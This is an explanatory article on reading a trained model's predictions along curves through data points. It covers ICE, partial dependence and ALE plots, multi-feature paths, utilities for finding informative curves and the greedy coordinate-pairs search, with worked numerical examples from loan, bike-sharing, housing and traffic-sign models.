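# Reading a trained model's predictions along curves through data points

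## Trained models, feature space and plots of one feature at a time

A trained machine-learning model turns a description of a case into a number, such as a credit score or the probability of a disease. To see how that number depends on the description, one can start from a real case, change it step by step, and plot the model's output. Statisticians have long drawn such plots for changes in one feature, such as an applicant's income. Newer methods grew out of these plots and generalize them by letting several features change together along a curve.

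Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications, and an applicant who asks for a 48-month loan and has an account the bank lists as critical receives a low score. The applicant may want to know whether a shorter loan would have helped, and by how much. The bank's staff may want to know, more generally, whether the score ever goes down when income goes up. *Diagnostic Curves for Black Box Models* (Inouye, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses similar loan applications as its running example, with features such as the applicant's age, the duration of the loan and the credit history. Apley and Zhu (2016) point out in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* that lenders may also have to show regulators that a credit-risk model does not penalise applicants for their age or race.

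Test accuracy does not settle questions like these. Inouye and colleagues trained three different kinds of model on German loan data, and all three had a test accuracy close to 62%, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer one. A model can also score well on a test for bad reasons. Molnar (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretable Machine Learning*, mentions a medical model in which asthma predicted better outcomes for pneumonia patients, a pattern in the data that no doctor should act on.

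### The model as a function

To inspect a trained model, we treat it as a function f that takes an input x and returns a number. Training means choosing f from a large family of functions so that its predictions on past cases have a small error. After training, f no longer changes. If the model sorts cases into classes, f can return the probability of one class, such as "will repay".

Each input has d features, and the set of all inputs that the model accepts is its feature space. An application with 20 features is one point in a 20-dimensional space, with one coordinate per feature. The training data are n such points, x₁ to xₙ. Feature space contains far more than these points and their close neighbours, and some of the other points describe people who hardly exist. Inouye and colleagues give the example of someone with a high income who also receives social security benefits. The function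 f returns a number for these other points too, but that number is an extrapolation because there are no training cases nearby to check it against.

"Black box" access means that the inspector can send any input to f and read the output, but can do nothing else. Inouye and colleagues do not assume that f is continuous, because their method also has to work for random forests, which average many decision trees and so have outputs that move in jumps. Molnar adds that black-box methods usually need some data besides the prediction function, but never the model's internal weights. Most of these methods alter some data points, collect the model's predictions for the altered points, and summarise the predictions. Since none of these steps depends on what is inside the model, an inspector can run the same method on a neural network and a decision tree and compare the results directly.

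The results describe only f. Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models"*, distinguishes explaining a machine, where f is fixed and known through its outputs, from explaining the real world, where the question is what would happen if someone intervened. A plot may show that the score rises with income, but inferring from it that a pay rise would make this applicant more likely to repay requires assumptions about causes.

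### One applicant, one feature

A function of 20 variables has no graph that anyone can look at. The easiest way out is to let one feature vary and leave the others alone. Take a real data point x₀, pick feature i, and let t run from the smallest to the largest value of that feature in the data:

ICE(t) = f(x₀ with feature i set to t)

In practice the inspector copies the application fifty times, writes a different loan duration into each copy, sends all fifty to the model and plots the scores against duration. Where t equals the applicant's real duration, the plot passes through the model's score for the original application.

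The altered application moves through feature space along a straight line parallel to one axis, a single-feature curve. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced the now common name, individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which people also use for the plotted scores. The idea is older than the name, and Apley and Zhu list Cook's 1995 "conditional response" plots as a relative. Goldstein and colleagues proposed drawing one such curve for every data point in a single chart. The curves tend to start at very different heights, so the paper also offers a centred version, which subtracts from each curve its value at a common starting point. All the curves then begin at zero, and the chart shows only how much the prediction changes from there.

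### The average over the data

Partial dependence is the average of those curves. For n data points,

PD(t) = (1/n) · Σₖ f(xₖ with feature i set to t)

where the sum runs over k = 1 to n. One sets every applicant's loan duration to 24 months, keeps everything else in each application as it was, and averages the n scores. Then one does the same for 25 months, and so on along the axis. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, introduced the plot to interpret boosted trees (sums of many small decision trees), and noted that it works for any black-box method. His definition is an expectation over the distribution that the other features have in the whole population, whatever the value of feature i, and the formula above estimates it from the training data.

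How well the average summarizes the curves depends on f. If f is the sum of a part that depends only on feature i and a part that depends only on the other features, the ICE curves for feature i differ only in height. Partial dependence has the same shape as each curve, so averaging loses nothing about the effect of feature i. Friedman showed that the same holds when f is the product of two such parts, except that the curves then differ in scale. For other functions, he suggested drawing what are now called ICE curves for a few randomly chosen data points next to the average, to see how far they stray from it.

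### Interaction and correlation

Two features interact when the effect of one on the prediction depends on the value of the other. For example, Apley and Zhu trained a small neural network on 17,393 hours of records from the bike-sharing scheme in Washington, D.C., to predict the number of rentals in each hour from 11 features. Bad weather lowers the prediction at any time of day, but most in the rush hours, when there are many riders. The interaction of weather and hour adds between about −50 and 60 rentals to the prediction, almost as wide a range as the average effect of weather.

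Interactions show up in an ICE plot as curves of different shapes. Goldstein and colleagues used the Boston housing data to predict the median home price of a census tract, and varied the average age of the homes. The partial dependence of the price on age is nearly flat, but the separate curves tend to rise with age in tracts whose homes have many rooms and fall in tracts whose homes have fewer.

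Two features are correlated when their values tend to go together in the data. The bike records contain both the air temperature and the "feeling temperature", which also reflects humidity and wind, and an hour with a high value of one nearly always has a high value of the other. Plotted against each other, the data points form a narrow band along a diagonal, with two empty corners. (Strictly, correlation is linear dependence, but any strong dependence leaves such gaps.) A single-feature curve that starts from a hot July afternoon and lowers the feeling temperature to near freezing, with the air temperature unchanged, enters an empty corner. The model still makes predictions there, for weather that does not occur, and the partial dependence plot includes them in its average.

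Correlation is a property of the data, while interaction is a property of f. They are easy to confuse because both involve a pair of features, but simulated examples show that either can occur without the other. In an example by Apley and Zhu, two features are almost equal at every data point, and the outcome is the first plus the square of the second. The features are strongly correlated but do not interact, because the outcome is a plain sum. Goldstein and colleagues drew three features independently of one another, and made the outcome fall by 5 for each unit of the second feature when the third is negative and rise by 5 otherwise. These features are uncorrelated, but the second and third interact so strongly that the rising and falling curves cancel and their average is flat.

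### Accumulated local effects

Apley and Zhu designed a third kind of plot, accumulated local effects or ALE, for correlated features. Its principle is to change a feature only a little, and only at data points that already have about the right value of it. The procedure begins by cutting the range of feature i into K intervals with end points z₀ < z₁ < … < z_K. They place the cuts so that each interval holds roughly the same number of data points, and used K = 100 for the bike data. For each interval j, one takes the nⱼ data points whose own value of feature i lies inside it and computes

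Δⱼ = (1/nⱼ) · Σₖ [ f(xₖ with feature i set to zⱼ) − f(xₖ with feature i set to zⱼ₋₁) ]

where the sum runs over those nⱼ points alone. This is the average change in the prediction as the feature crosses the interval. The height of the ALE curve at t is then the running total of these changes,

ALE(t) = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δⱼ − c

where j is the interval that contains t, and the constant c moves the whole curve up or down so that its average over the data is zero. If the average changes across three income bands are +4, +3 and −1 points of credit score, the curve, before centring, stands at 4, 7 and 6. When f is smooth and the intervals shrink, the sum becomes an integral of the average slope of f in the direction of feature i.

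The ALE formula uses differences between predictions because plotting the average prediction in each income band, though simpler, would mix the effect of income with the effects of other features. People with high incomes also tend to differ in other ways, such as in their age or savings. The formula compares each applicant only with a copy of the same applicant with a different income, so the applicant's other characteristics cancel out in the subtraction.

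For the bike network, the ALE plot of feeling temperature rises to a peak at about 26 degrees Celsius and then declines, whereas the partial dependence plot of the same network keeps rising past 40. ALE also needs fewer queries to the model. Each data point falls into one interval and so needs two queries, which makes 34,786 per feature for the bike data. A partial dependence plot with 100 grid values needs 1,739,300.

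An ALE curve adds up many small effects, each measured on different people. Apley and Zhu stress that it should not be read as showing what would happen to one applicant whose income rose from the bottom of the range to the top while everything else stayed the same.

### How many plots, and in which directions

A data set with n points and d features gives n × d single-feature curves. The bike records, a small data set by current standards, give 17,393 × 11 = 191,323. Drawing all the curves for each feature in one chart reduces this to 11 charts, but the lines overlap. *VINE* (2019), a paper on visualising interactions, observes that this overlap can hide the curves of interest. Averaging the curves gives clean charts but removes the differences between individuals. Neither ICE nor partial dependence includes a rule for choosing which plots to examine. According to Inouye and colleagues,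 people often sort them by variance or range, which puts the steepest plots first whether or not they are unusual.

The other limit is that each of these plots follows a single axis of feature space. Friedman's method extends to two features at once, which gives a surface instead of a line, but 11 features make 55 pairs, and there is no simple way to plot more than two features. Yet the change that matters to an applicant may well involve several features, such as a shorter loan, a smaller amount and a higher income. In feature space, that change is a slanting line, or a curve if the features change at uneven rates. A slanting line through the applicant's point meets the applicant's d single-feature curves only at that point, so none of the d plots shows the score anywhere else on the line.

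## Defining a curve through a data point and reading predictions along it

To plot the score for a loan that becomes shorter and smaller at the same time, the inspector has to fix a route through feature space, with a value for every feature at each stage. Inouye and colleagues defined such a route in 2019 as a continuous map

φ: [0,1] → X, with φ(t₀) = x₀ for some t₀ in [0,1].

The feature space X must be a metric space, meaning that a distance is defined between any two inputs. The real data point x₀ is the curve's anchor point and may lie anywhere on the curve, including at an end. The variable t measures progress along the curve, so φ(0) and φ(1) are the inputs at the two ends and φ(t₀) is x₀, the unaltered application. Many authors call such a curve a "path". Brenning (2021), in *Transforming Feature Space to Interpret Machine Learning Models*, uses that word more loosely, for any one-dimensional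 route through feature space, whether or not it passes through a data point.

The response along the curve is the function r(t) = f(φ(t)). However many features change, r has one input and one output, so it can be plotted on an ordinary graph. Each point on the graph shows the model's exact output for a complete application. Some other explanation methods approximate the model near x₀ with a simple substitute, and Inouye and colleagues object that the quality of the approximation is often unknown.

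### What continuity rules out

A curve is continuous if small steps in t always lead to small steps in feature space. More exactly, for any t and any distance ε > 0, φ(s) lies within ε of φ(t) whenever s is close enough to t. This excludes a curve on which the loan term jumps from 48 months to 24. On a continuous curve, a jump in the response can only come from a jump in f. Without continuity, the curve could pass through unrelated applicants in any order, and a sudden fall in the score might only reflect a large difference between two consecutive applicants.

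A continuous curve can still have a corner, as when the applicant first shortens the loan and then reduces the amount. It can pause, double back or cross itself. It can also run through regions with no data, unless the inspector limits how sparse the data along it can be.

The definition puts no such condition on f because it also has to cover random forests. A decision tree tests one feature against a threshold at each branch, for example whether the loan runs for at most 30 months, and gives the same prediction to all inputs that end up in the same leaf. The *Decision Trees* page in the manual for scikit-learn, a popular software library, describes the predictions as piecewise constant and "neither smooth nor continuous". Each leaf corresponds to a box with sides parallel to the axes, so *Asymptotic Normality for Multivariate Random Forest Estimators* (2020) writes a fitted tree as a weighted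 sum of functions, each equal to 1 inside one box and 0 outside it.

A decision tree divides feature space into boxes and predicts a constant value in each, so its prediction along a curve stays level within a box and may jump where the curve enters another. A random forest averages many trees, which makes the jumps smaller and more frequent. If one tree out of 100 changes its prediction from 0.2 to 0.6 at a boundary, the average moves by 0.004. Many steps of that size look like a smooth line on a plot of ordinary scale.

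### A worked example

Take a model with two features, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂, and the anchor point (1, 2), where the prediction is 1 + 2 = 3. Let the first feature rise exactly as fast as the second falls:

φ(t) = (1 + t, 2 − t), for t from −1 to 1.

At t = 0 the curve is at the anchor. Putting the two coordinates into f gives the response

r(t) = (1 + t)² + (2 − t) = 3 + t + t².

The definition asks for the interval [0,1], which a change of variable supplies. With t = 2u − 1, the curve becomes (2u, 3 − 2u) for u from 0 to 1, the anchor sits at u₀ = 0.5, and the response is 3 − 2u + 4u². Both versions pass through the same inputs and give the same predictions:

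| t | u | x₁ | x₂ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.75 |
| 0 (anchor) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The derivative of 3 + t + t² is 1 + 2t, so the slope at the anchor is 1. The chain rule gives the same number from the model and the curve separately. It multiplies the model's sensitivity to each feature by the rate at which the curve changes that feature, and adds the products:

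r′(t) = ∂f/∂x₁ · φ₁′(t) + ∂f/∂x₂ · φ₂′(t).

At (1, 2) the model's partial derivatives are 2x₁ = 2 and 1, and the curve changes the features at the rates 1 and −1, so the slope along the curve is 2·1 + 1·(−1) = 1. At t = −0.5 the partial derivatives are both 1, the two effects cancel, and the slope is zero. The response is lowest there, although the prediction still depends on both features.

### Reading the response

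The height of the plot at t₀ should equal the model's prediction for the real case, so comparing the two is a simple check that the inspector has built the curve correctly. The rest of the plot shows predictions for altered cases. If the bank accepts scores of 3.5 or more, the applicant in the example crosses that threshold at t ≈ 0.37, at the input (1.37, 1.63). This input is a counterfactual, an altered application that gets a different decision. A counterfactual found this way need not be the nearest one. Here, raising x₁ alone to about 1.22 also brings the score to 3.5, with less than half the movement in feature space. *The What-If Tool* (2019) describes an interactive program for probing models. The program marks the case's original feature value and the classification threshold on its plots for single features. The same two marks work equally well on a curve along which several features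 change.

The slope at the anchor is the prediction's initial rate of change as the case moves along the curve, and it gives little information about larger changes. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, recommend subtracting two actual predictions instead of extending a tangent, because the tangent's error can be almost as large as the change in the prediction. In the worked example, the tangent at the anchor reaches 4 at t = 1, where the model returns 5, and 2 at the other end, where the model returns 3.

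A tree's prediction has zero slope almost everywhere and changes only at jumps. Scholbeck and colleagues illustrate this with a decision tree that approximates a quadratic relationship. At x = −2.5 the tree's slope is zero, but a one-unit step to −1.5 crosses a jump. They add that a step in several features at once is more likely to cross a jump, since it can meet thresholds on any of them. Smoothing a forest is another way to get informative slopes. *Improving Random Forests by Smoothing* (2025) replaces the prediction at a point with a weighted average of the constant values in the regions around it. Those slopes belong to the smoothed model, though, and a bank that runs the original forest would still have the jumps.

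A difference between two predictions is exact, but it leaves out everything that happens on the way. From t = −1 to the anchor, the difference is zero, because the model returns 3 at both points, yet the response falls to 2.75 between them. If the bank had expected the score to rise steadily along this curve, the dip would be the thing to look into. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore supplement the difference with a measure of how closely the response follows the straight line between its two end values. It works like R² in regression:

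1 − (squared deviation from the straight line) / (squared deviation from the response's own mean),

where both deviations are integrals along the path. A perfectly straight response scores 1. From the anchor to t = 1, the worked example scores about 0.90. From the anchor back to t = −1 it scores −5, because the straight line is level at 3 and fits the dip much worse than the mean does.

A model's predictions along a single curve can be plotted as a line however many features change, though the plot leaves out all combinations of feature values that are not on the curve. Scholbeck and colleagues hold that plots no longer work once more than two features change, and that a number is needed instead. That is true of a plot meant to cover every combination.

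### The speed of travel

Slopes also depend on how fast the inputs change with t. In the rescaled version of the worked example, the derivative is 8u − 2, which equals 2 at the anchor instead of 1, because one unit of u moves the inputs as far as two units of t. The speed can also vary along the curve. Replacing t with s³ gives the curve (1 + s³, 2 − s³) for s from −1 to 1. It still starts at (0, 3), passes through the anchor and ends at (2, 1), but the inputs change very slowly near the anchor. The response becomes 3 + s³ + s⁶, and its slope at the anchor is zero. Someone who saw only this plot might conclude that the model hardly reacts to small changes in the application.

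All three versions give the same predictions, with a dip of the same depth at the same inputs. Changing the speed also doesn't affect the size of a jump or whether the response rises along the whole curve. It changes only the horizontal spacing. Scholbeck and colleagues remove the effect of this spacing from their measure by multiplying the integrand by the curve's speed, the length of the vector φ′(t), so that the integral runs over distance travelled. On a straight path along which the features change by h₁, …, hₛ in total, the speed is the constant √(h₁² + … + hₛ²), which cancels when one integral is divided by the other.

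Dividing the slope by the speed in the same way gives 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 per unit of distance at the anchor in the worked example. This value is meaningful only if the distance is, and the distance depends on the features' units. If one feature is a loan amount in marks and the other a duration in months, a change of 500 marks adds far more to the distance than a change of 24 months. If the amount is in thousands of marks, the change in duration adds more.

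### Sample points and what lies between them

To draw the plot, a computer evaluates the response at a finite number of values of t and usually joins the results with lines. Suppose a tree's response is 0.4 up to t = 0.62 and 0.7 from there on, and it is sampled at t = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The plot shows a ramp between t = 0.5 and t = 0.75, and the jump could be anywhere in that interval. If the response instead rises to 0.7 at t = 0.55 and drops back at t = 0.7, all five samples are 0.4 and the plot is a flat line. Nine evenly spaced samples would catch this rise but could miss a narrower one, and with black-box access alone, no finite number of samples can rule out such a rise.

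Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found such a gap in a network that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. They varied the distance of an oncoming aircraft along a line and recorded which turn the network recommended. The sampled plot contained a long stretch of "weak left". When they computed the recommendations exactly along the same line, they found a region of "strong left" inside that stretch, between the sample points. They note that nobody knows in advance how densely to sample to catch all dangerous behaviour.

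Their exact method needs the network's weights and works for piecewise-linear networks, such as those built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Along a straight line, the input to each first-layer unit changes at a constant rate, so the method can calculate where it crosses zero. Between neighbouring crossings, the layer acts as a linear function and maps the segment to another straight segment. The method repeats this calculation on each segment, layer by layer, until it has found every point where the response bends. Linear interpolation between these points is exact. For networks with more than 60,000 units, the computation often takes only seconds.

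Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate the method with a toy loan model. A 20-year-old who earns $30,000 a year expects their income to rise steadily to $50,000 by age 30, so age and income change together along a line that starts at the anchor. The model has two outputs, a score for approving the loan and an extra premium. The exact response bends at ages of about 23.3 and 26.7. Computing the outputs at these points shows that the score stays at 0 until the first bend and then climbs to 2 at age 30, while the premium falls from 4 to 0 by the second bend and stays there. A plot that sampled only the two end points would wrongly show the score rising from age 20.

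A similar calculation works for a tree with known thresholds. On the line x₀ + s·v, the test "feature i is at most c" changes its result at s = (c − x₀ᵢ)/vᵢ, where x₀ᵢ is the applicant's value of the feature and vᵢ is not zero. Listing these values of s for all tests gives every place where the response could jump.

### Straight lines

For tables of numeric features, Inouye and colleagues use straight lines:

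φ(s) = x₀ + s·v.

The direction v has one entry per feature, which sets how fast that feature changes. The entry is zero if the feature keeps the applicant's value. A single non-zero entry gives a single-feature curve. In the 2019 version, a curve may change one to three numeric features. This limit keeps the plot readable, because a viewer has to track every feature that changes. The inspector can choose v by hand or find it by optimisation.

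A line has no natural end, so the method cuts it off where the first feature would leave its range in the data. Suppose that loan durations in the data run from 6 to 60 months and amounts from 500 to 15,000 marks, and that the applicant has asked for 6,000 marks over 48 months. Each unit of s reduces the duration by 6 months and the amount by 500 marks. The duration, 48 − 6s, stays within its range for s between −2 and 7, and the amount, 6,000 − 500s, stays within its range for s between −18 and 11. Both are in range for s between −2 and 7, so the line runs from 7,000 marks over 60 months to 2,500 marks over 6 months. Rescaling s to [0,1] moves the anchor from s = 0 to t₀ = 2/9.

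These limits apply to each feature separately, so the line may still enter regions without data when features are correlated. Inouye and colleagues mention that one can shorten the line further by estimating the data's density.

Brenning also suggests dividing the data into clusters of similar points and drawing a line between the centres of two clusters, or, in satellite images, for example, between the colour spectra of pure asphalt and pure water. The line from a to b is (1 − t)·a + t·b, but Brenning prints the cluster version as c₁ + t·c₂, which does not reach c₂. The centre of a cluster is an average and rarely a real data point, so a line between two centres usually has no anchor in the sense of the 2019 definition.

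### Rotation, blur and other known transformations

The features of an image are its pixel values, and a straight line between two images rarely passes through another realistic image. For example, at the midpoint between an upright stop sign and the same sign turned by 90 degrees, each pixel is the average of its two values, so the image looks like a double exposure of two faint signs. A path between the two images that passes through the sign turned by 45 degrees has to be curved.

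Inouye and colleagues build such curves from operations whose effect on an image is already known. Each operation λ has a strength between 0 and 1, and at strength 0 it leaves the image as it is. For rotation, strength 1 could stand for 180 degrees. With two operations the curve is

φ(t) = λ⁽²⁾( λ⁽¹⁾(x₀ at strength v₁t) at strength v₂t ),

and more operations extend the chain. If the first is rotation with v₁ = 0.5 and the second is blur with v₂ = 0.2, the curve ends with a sign turned by 90 degrees and blurred at a fifth of full strength. Halfway along, the sign has turned by 45 degrees and the blur is at a tenth. All strengths are zero at t = 0, so the curve begins at the anchor. It is a straight line in the space of strengths and a bent curve in the space of pixels. A generative model can produce bent curves too, when there is no list of known operations to draw on.

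The order of the operations is part of the definition, since a different order can give a different image. For example, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, brightening a pixel at 0.5 by 0.2 and then doubling its distance from mid-grey gives 0.9, but doubling the distance first gives 0.7. The operations also have to change the image gradually as their strength grows, or the curve would not be continuous. One example from Inouye and colleagues is removing a letter from a stop sign, and the letter would have to fade out for the curve to be continuous.

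They tested the idea on a network trained on German traffic signs, with 97% test accuracy, using rotation, blur, brightening, loss of colour and change of contrast. When they rotated a stop sign, the score dropped at intermediate angles and recovered once the sign was almost upside down. They suggest that the network identifies a white horizontal region and ignores the letters. The plot supports the first claim fairly directly. An octagon's outline looks the same after every eighth of a turn, so the outline alone cannot explain a recovery near half a turn, while a horizontal band would. The plot is weaker evidence that the network ignores the letters, because the upside-down word fills the same strip of the sign as before. A curve that gradually blurs the word into a plain white band would test that more directly.

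### Switching a category

Many features, such as whether a bank account is critical, have no values between their categories. Defining a distance between the categories does not let a continuous curve go from one to the other. Models often store a category as a column of zeros and ones, and a straight line could pass through 0.5 in that column. The model would return a prediction there, but no applicant has that value.

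In the 2019 version, Inouye and colleagues also let the inspector change one discrete feature, say from a critical account to a normal one. The new value stays fixed along the whole curve while the numeric features vary as before. The curve then passes through the altered application, so the applicant's own prediction appears as a separate dot above or below the plotted line.

We can add the account to the worked example by having the model subtract x₁ from the score if the account is critical. An applicant at (1, 2) with a critical account now scores 3 − 1 = 2. With the account switched to normal, the response is still 3 + t + t², which is 3 at t = 0. The gap of 1 between the dot and the line is the effect of the switch alone. Without the switch, the response would be 2 + t², which is flat at the anchor. The plotted line has a slope of 1 there, so that slope is not the applicant's present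 sensitivity to the numeric changes. The gap between the two responses also varies along the curve, from 0 at t = −1 to 2 at t = 1, because the account interacts with x₁ in this model.

Scholbeck and colleagues call the vertical gap at the anchor an observation-wise categorical marginal effect. The more common procedure in statistics sets every case first to a reference category and then to another, so both predictions may be for invented cases. Scholbeck and colleagues use the observed category for one of the two predictions. For a Boston district that does not border the Charles River, they take the model's predicted house price for the same district on the river and subtract the predicted price for the district as it is.

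*Automated Dependence Plots* (2020), Inouye and colleagues' revision of the paper, restricts the definitions to numeric features for simplicity and mentions bar charts as an option for categorical ones. The restriction excludes 13 of the 20 features in the German loan data. The program released with the revision has some simple support for categorical features.

### Labelling the horizontal axis

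In a single-feature plot, the horizontal axis is in the feature's units. When several features change, t has no unit, and an applicant couldn't interpret a tick marked "0.6". Labelling the axis with just one of the features would be worse, because a reader would attribute the whole change in the score to that feature.

Inouye and colleagues write the values of all changing features under each tick. For the loan in the straight-line example, the labels would go from "60 months, 7,000 marks" to "6 months, 2,500 marks", with "48 months, 6,000 marks" at the anchor. In the opening figure of the revised paper, the loan amount and the applicant's age change together, and a red point marks the applicant. The axis does not show the fixed features, although the predictions would generally look different if those features had other values. If the curve also switches a category, the reader needs to know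 the old and new values to understand why the dot is off the line.

On a straight line, each feature changes by the same amount between ticks at equal intervals of t. If the curve bends or changes speed, the labels change by uneven amounts from tick to tick, and a steep part of the plot may only mean that the features are changing quickly there. For images, Inouye and colleagues place a row of pictures along the curve instead of numbers, so readers can see how far the stop sign has turned when the score begins to fall.

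## Searching for the curve that shows the most

Infinitely many curves pass through any data point, and even the straight lines are too many to look at. If each of seven numeric features may rise, fall or stay the same, all at equal rates, 1,093 different lines run through the applicant's point. With 20 features there are about 1.7 billion, and allowing unequal rates and bends adds infinitely more. Inouye and colleagues therefore give each curve a number, its utility, and search for the curve with the highest utility. The right utility depends on whether the inspector wants to check if the loan score ever falls as income rises, for example, or to find the changes that matter most to a single applicant.

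### Distance from another model

A contrast utility measures how far the model's predictions along the curve are from those of a reference model g:

U(φ) = ∫₀¹ ℓ( f(φ(t)), g(φ(t)) ) dt

Here ℓ is a loss function, such as the squared or absolute difference. With the absolute difference, U is the area between the two lines on the plot.

The simplest reference is a constant equal to the anchor's prediction, f(x₀). The utility is then highest for the curve along which the prediction differs most from f(x₀) on average. For one loan applicant with a critical account, the curve found this way changes the loan duration and the applicant's age while switching the credit history to "all credits paid back".

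A bank may want to replace a linear model whose coefficients its experts have checked. It can use the old model as g and search for the curve along which the new model differs most from the old one. Inouye and colleagues suggest comparing a random forest with a neural network in the same way.

The reference can also be a local approximation of f, such as its tangent at the anchor or the output of LIME, a popular explanation method. A high utility then means the explanation is misleading somewhere on the curve. In one of the paper's loan plots, a gradient-based approximation is close to the model for durations above 46 months but far from it for shorter ones.

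### Distance from a property

A bank may expect the score to rise with income without having any view on how steeply. There is no single reference model for that expectation, so the property utility uses a whole set H of acceptable responses and measures the distance to the nearest one:

U(φ) = min over h in H of ∫₀¹ ℓ( f(φ(t)), h(t) ) dt

If H contains all functions that never fall, the utility is zero for a response that never falls and positive for one that dips. Isotonic regression, a standard procedure, finds the nearest function that never falls at a finite number of sample points. It goes through the values from left to right and, where one is lower than the value before it, replaces both with their mean. If that mean is still lower than the value before it, the procedure averages in that value too, and continues backward as needed.

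Take the worked example from the previous section, with f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂ and the curve (1 + t, 2 − t). At t = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 the response is 3, 2.75, 3, 3.75 and 5. The second value is lower than the first, so both become 2.875, and the other three stay as they are. The fit misses two values by 0.125 each, which gives a mean squared loss of (2 × 0.125²)/5 = 0.00625. The same five values are much further from most other references:

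| Reference | Its values at the five points | Mean squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, equal to the anchor's prediction | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0.925 |
| Tangent at the anchor | 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4 | 0.425 |
| Best straight line | 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 | 0.175 |
| Best function that never falls | 2.875, 2.875, 3, 3.75, 5 | 0.00625 |
| Best function with slopes between −2 and 2 | 3, 2.75, 3, 3.875, 4.875 | 0.00625 |

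The last row uses a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the response may change: |h(t₂) − h(t₁)| ≤ L·|t₂ − t₁| for all t₁ and t₂. Here L = 2. Only the final step breaks the bound, rising by 1.25 when the limit is 1, and the best fit splits the excess between the last two values. The loss equals the one in the row above only by coincidence. Inouye and colleagues compute such fits by least squares, solving for the starting value and the slopes between neighbouring sample points.

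For monotonicity, Inouye and colleagues define H as the set of all monotonic functions, which includes falling ones, so a model whose score fell steadily with income would get a utility of zero. A bank that expects the score to rise with income has to restrict H to functions that never fall. The Lipschitz bound L limits change per unit of t, which runs from 0 to 1 on every curve, whatever its length. The same L therefore allows less change per month of loan duration on a long line than on a short one.

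Every utility here averages over the curve, so narrow deviations add little to the utility. With squared loss and a constant reference, a drop of 0.2 over a hundredth of the curve adds 0.0004, the same as a drop of 0.02 along all of it. Someone looking for sudden spikes would need a different utility, such as the largest fall between any two points of the response.

### Greedy coordinate pairs

Black-box access provides no derivatives to guide the search. Inouye and colleagues search over straight lines x₀ + s·v with an algorithm they call greedy coordinate pairs, which keeps v at length 1. The user chooses D, the maximum number of numeric features that may change, and M, which sets the grid of angles.

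1. Compute the utility of each single-feature line through the anchor, and start with the best.
2. For every pair of features i and j and every angle θ from 0, π/M, 2π/M, …, π, rotate v by θ in the plane of those two features. This replaces vᵢ with vᵢ cos θ − vⱼ sin θ, and vⱼ with vᵢ sin θ + vⱼ cos θ. Discard any result that changes more than D features, and move to the direction with the highest utility.
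3. Repeat step 2 until v stops changing.
4. With v fixed, choose the best permitted switch of a category. Go back to step 2, and stop when neither v nor the category changes any more.

Suppose v changes only the loan amount. Rotating it by 30 degrees towards duration gives a line on which the amount changes at a rate of 0.87 and the duration at 0.5. Rotating it by 90 degrees replaces the amount with the duration, so the algorithm can drop a feature it chose early even after reaching the limit of D. Angles beyond 180 degrees repeat the same lines in reverse.

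The worked example is small enough to follow by hand. Let each line run one unit to either side of the anchor (1, 2), and use the squared difference from the constant 3. The utility of a direction (v₁, v₂) is

U = (2v₁ + v₂)²/3 + v₁⁴/5

The first feature alone gives a utility of 1.53 and the second alone 0.33, so the search starts with the first. With M = 8, the angles are 22.5 degrees apart. Rotating by 22.5 degrees gives the direction (0.92, 0.38) and a utility of 1.80, while rotating by 45 degrees gives 1.55. The search moves to the 22.5-degree direction and stops, since no further rotation improves the utility. Along this line, x₁ changes about 2.4 times as fast as x₂. With only two features, all later rotations land on the same grid of directions, so finding a more precise direction requires a larger M.

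Step 2 takes most of the computation. If k of the d features currently change, only pairs that include at least one of them can alter v. There are roughly k·d such pairs, so one pass computes the utility of about k·d·M lines, and each line needs a model query at every sample point. With seven features, M = 20 and 50 sample points per line, the first pass for one anchor takes 6 × 19 × 50 = 5,700 queries, because two of the 21 angles reproduce the current line. With 1,000 features, it takes nearly 950,000.

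A greedy search can also stop too early. Let f(x) = x₁x₂x₃, with the anchor at the origin. The response is flat along any line that changes only one or two of the features, because at least one factor stays at zero. The algorithm starts on a single feature. No rotation of a pair helps, so it stops with a utility of zero, even though the response is far from flat along the line that changes all three features equally.

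### Tests of the algorithm

Inouye and colleagues tested the search on a random forest trained on the German loan data, allowing up to three features to change. They also drew 10,000 random directions under the same limit. The best of these had a utility of 0.0007, while greedy coordinate pairs reached 0.0016. That is clearly better than chance, but the comparison doesn't show how close 0.0016 is to the true maximum.

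To test the algorithm against known answers, they generated random models from polynomials that were non-monotone only in certain directions. The algorithm found the optimal curve in 100%, 97% and 98% of the simulations for curves with at most one, two and three changing features, respectively. They attribute the few failures to cases that were hard to identify, such as an optimal curve that was almost constant. The simulations were fairly easy by design, because the utility had to be above a threshold in the right directions and close to zero in the wrong ones. A trained model may not have such a clear gap.

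### Loans, prisoners and traffic signs

The experiments from 2019–2020 apply the search to trained models. In the loan comparison, Inouye and colleagues looked for each model's least monotone curve. They trained on the seven numeric features only, because a category has no natural order along which a score could rise. They also let the anchor vary. A joint search over anchor and direction computes

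max over k, max over v of U(φ with anchor xₖ and direction v)

where k runs over a sample of data points, here 100 random applicants. The models had nearly the same test accuracy, but their worst curves differed a good deal. That of the gradient boosted trees was almost monotone, and those of the others, including a decision tree and a neural network, were far from it. Inouye and colleagues suggest that a lender may therefore prefer the boosted trees.

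Every curve in this comparison changes a single feature. With seven features and 100 applicants, there are only 700 candidates, so a computer can check each one without using rotations. The experiment shows the value of sorting curves by a property that matters instead of by their range, but it doesn't show that combining features would have revealed more. The search also covered all seven features, including age, though a lender may not object to a score that first rises and then falls with age.

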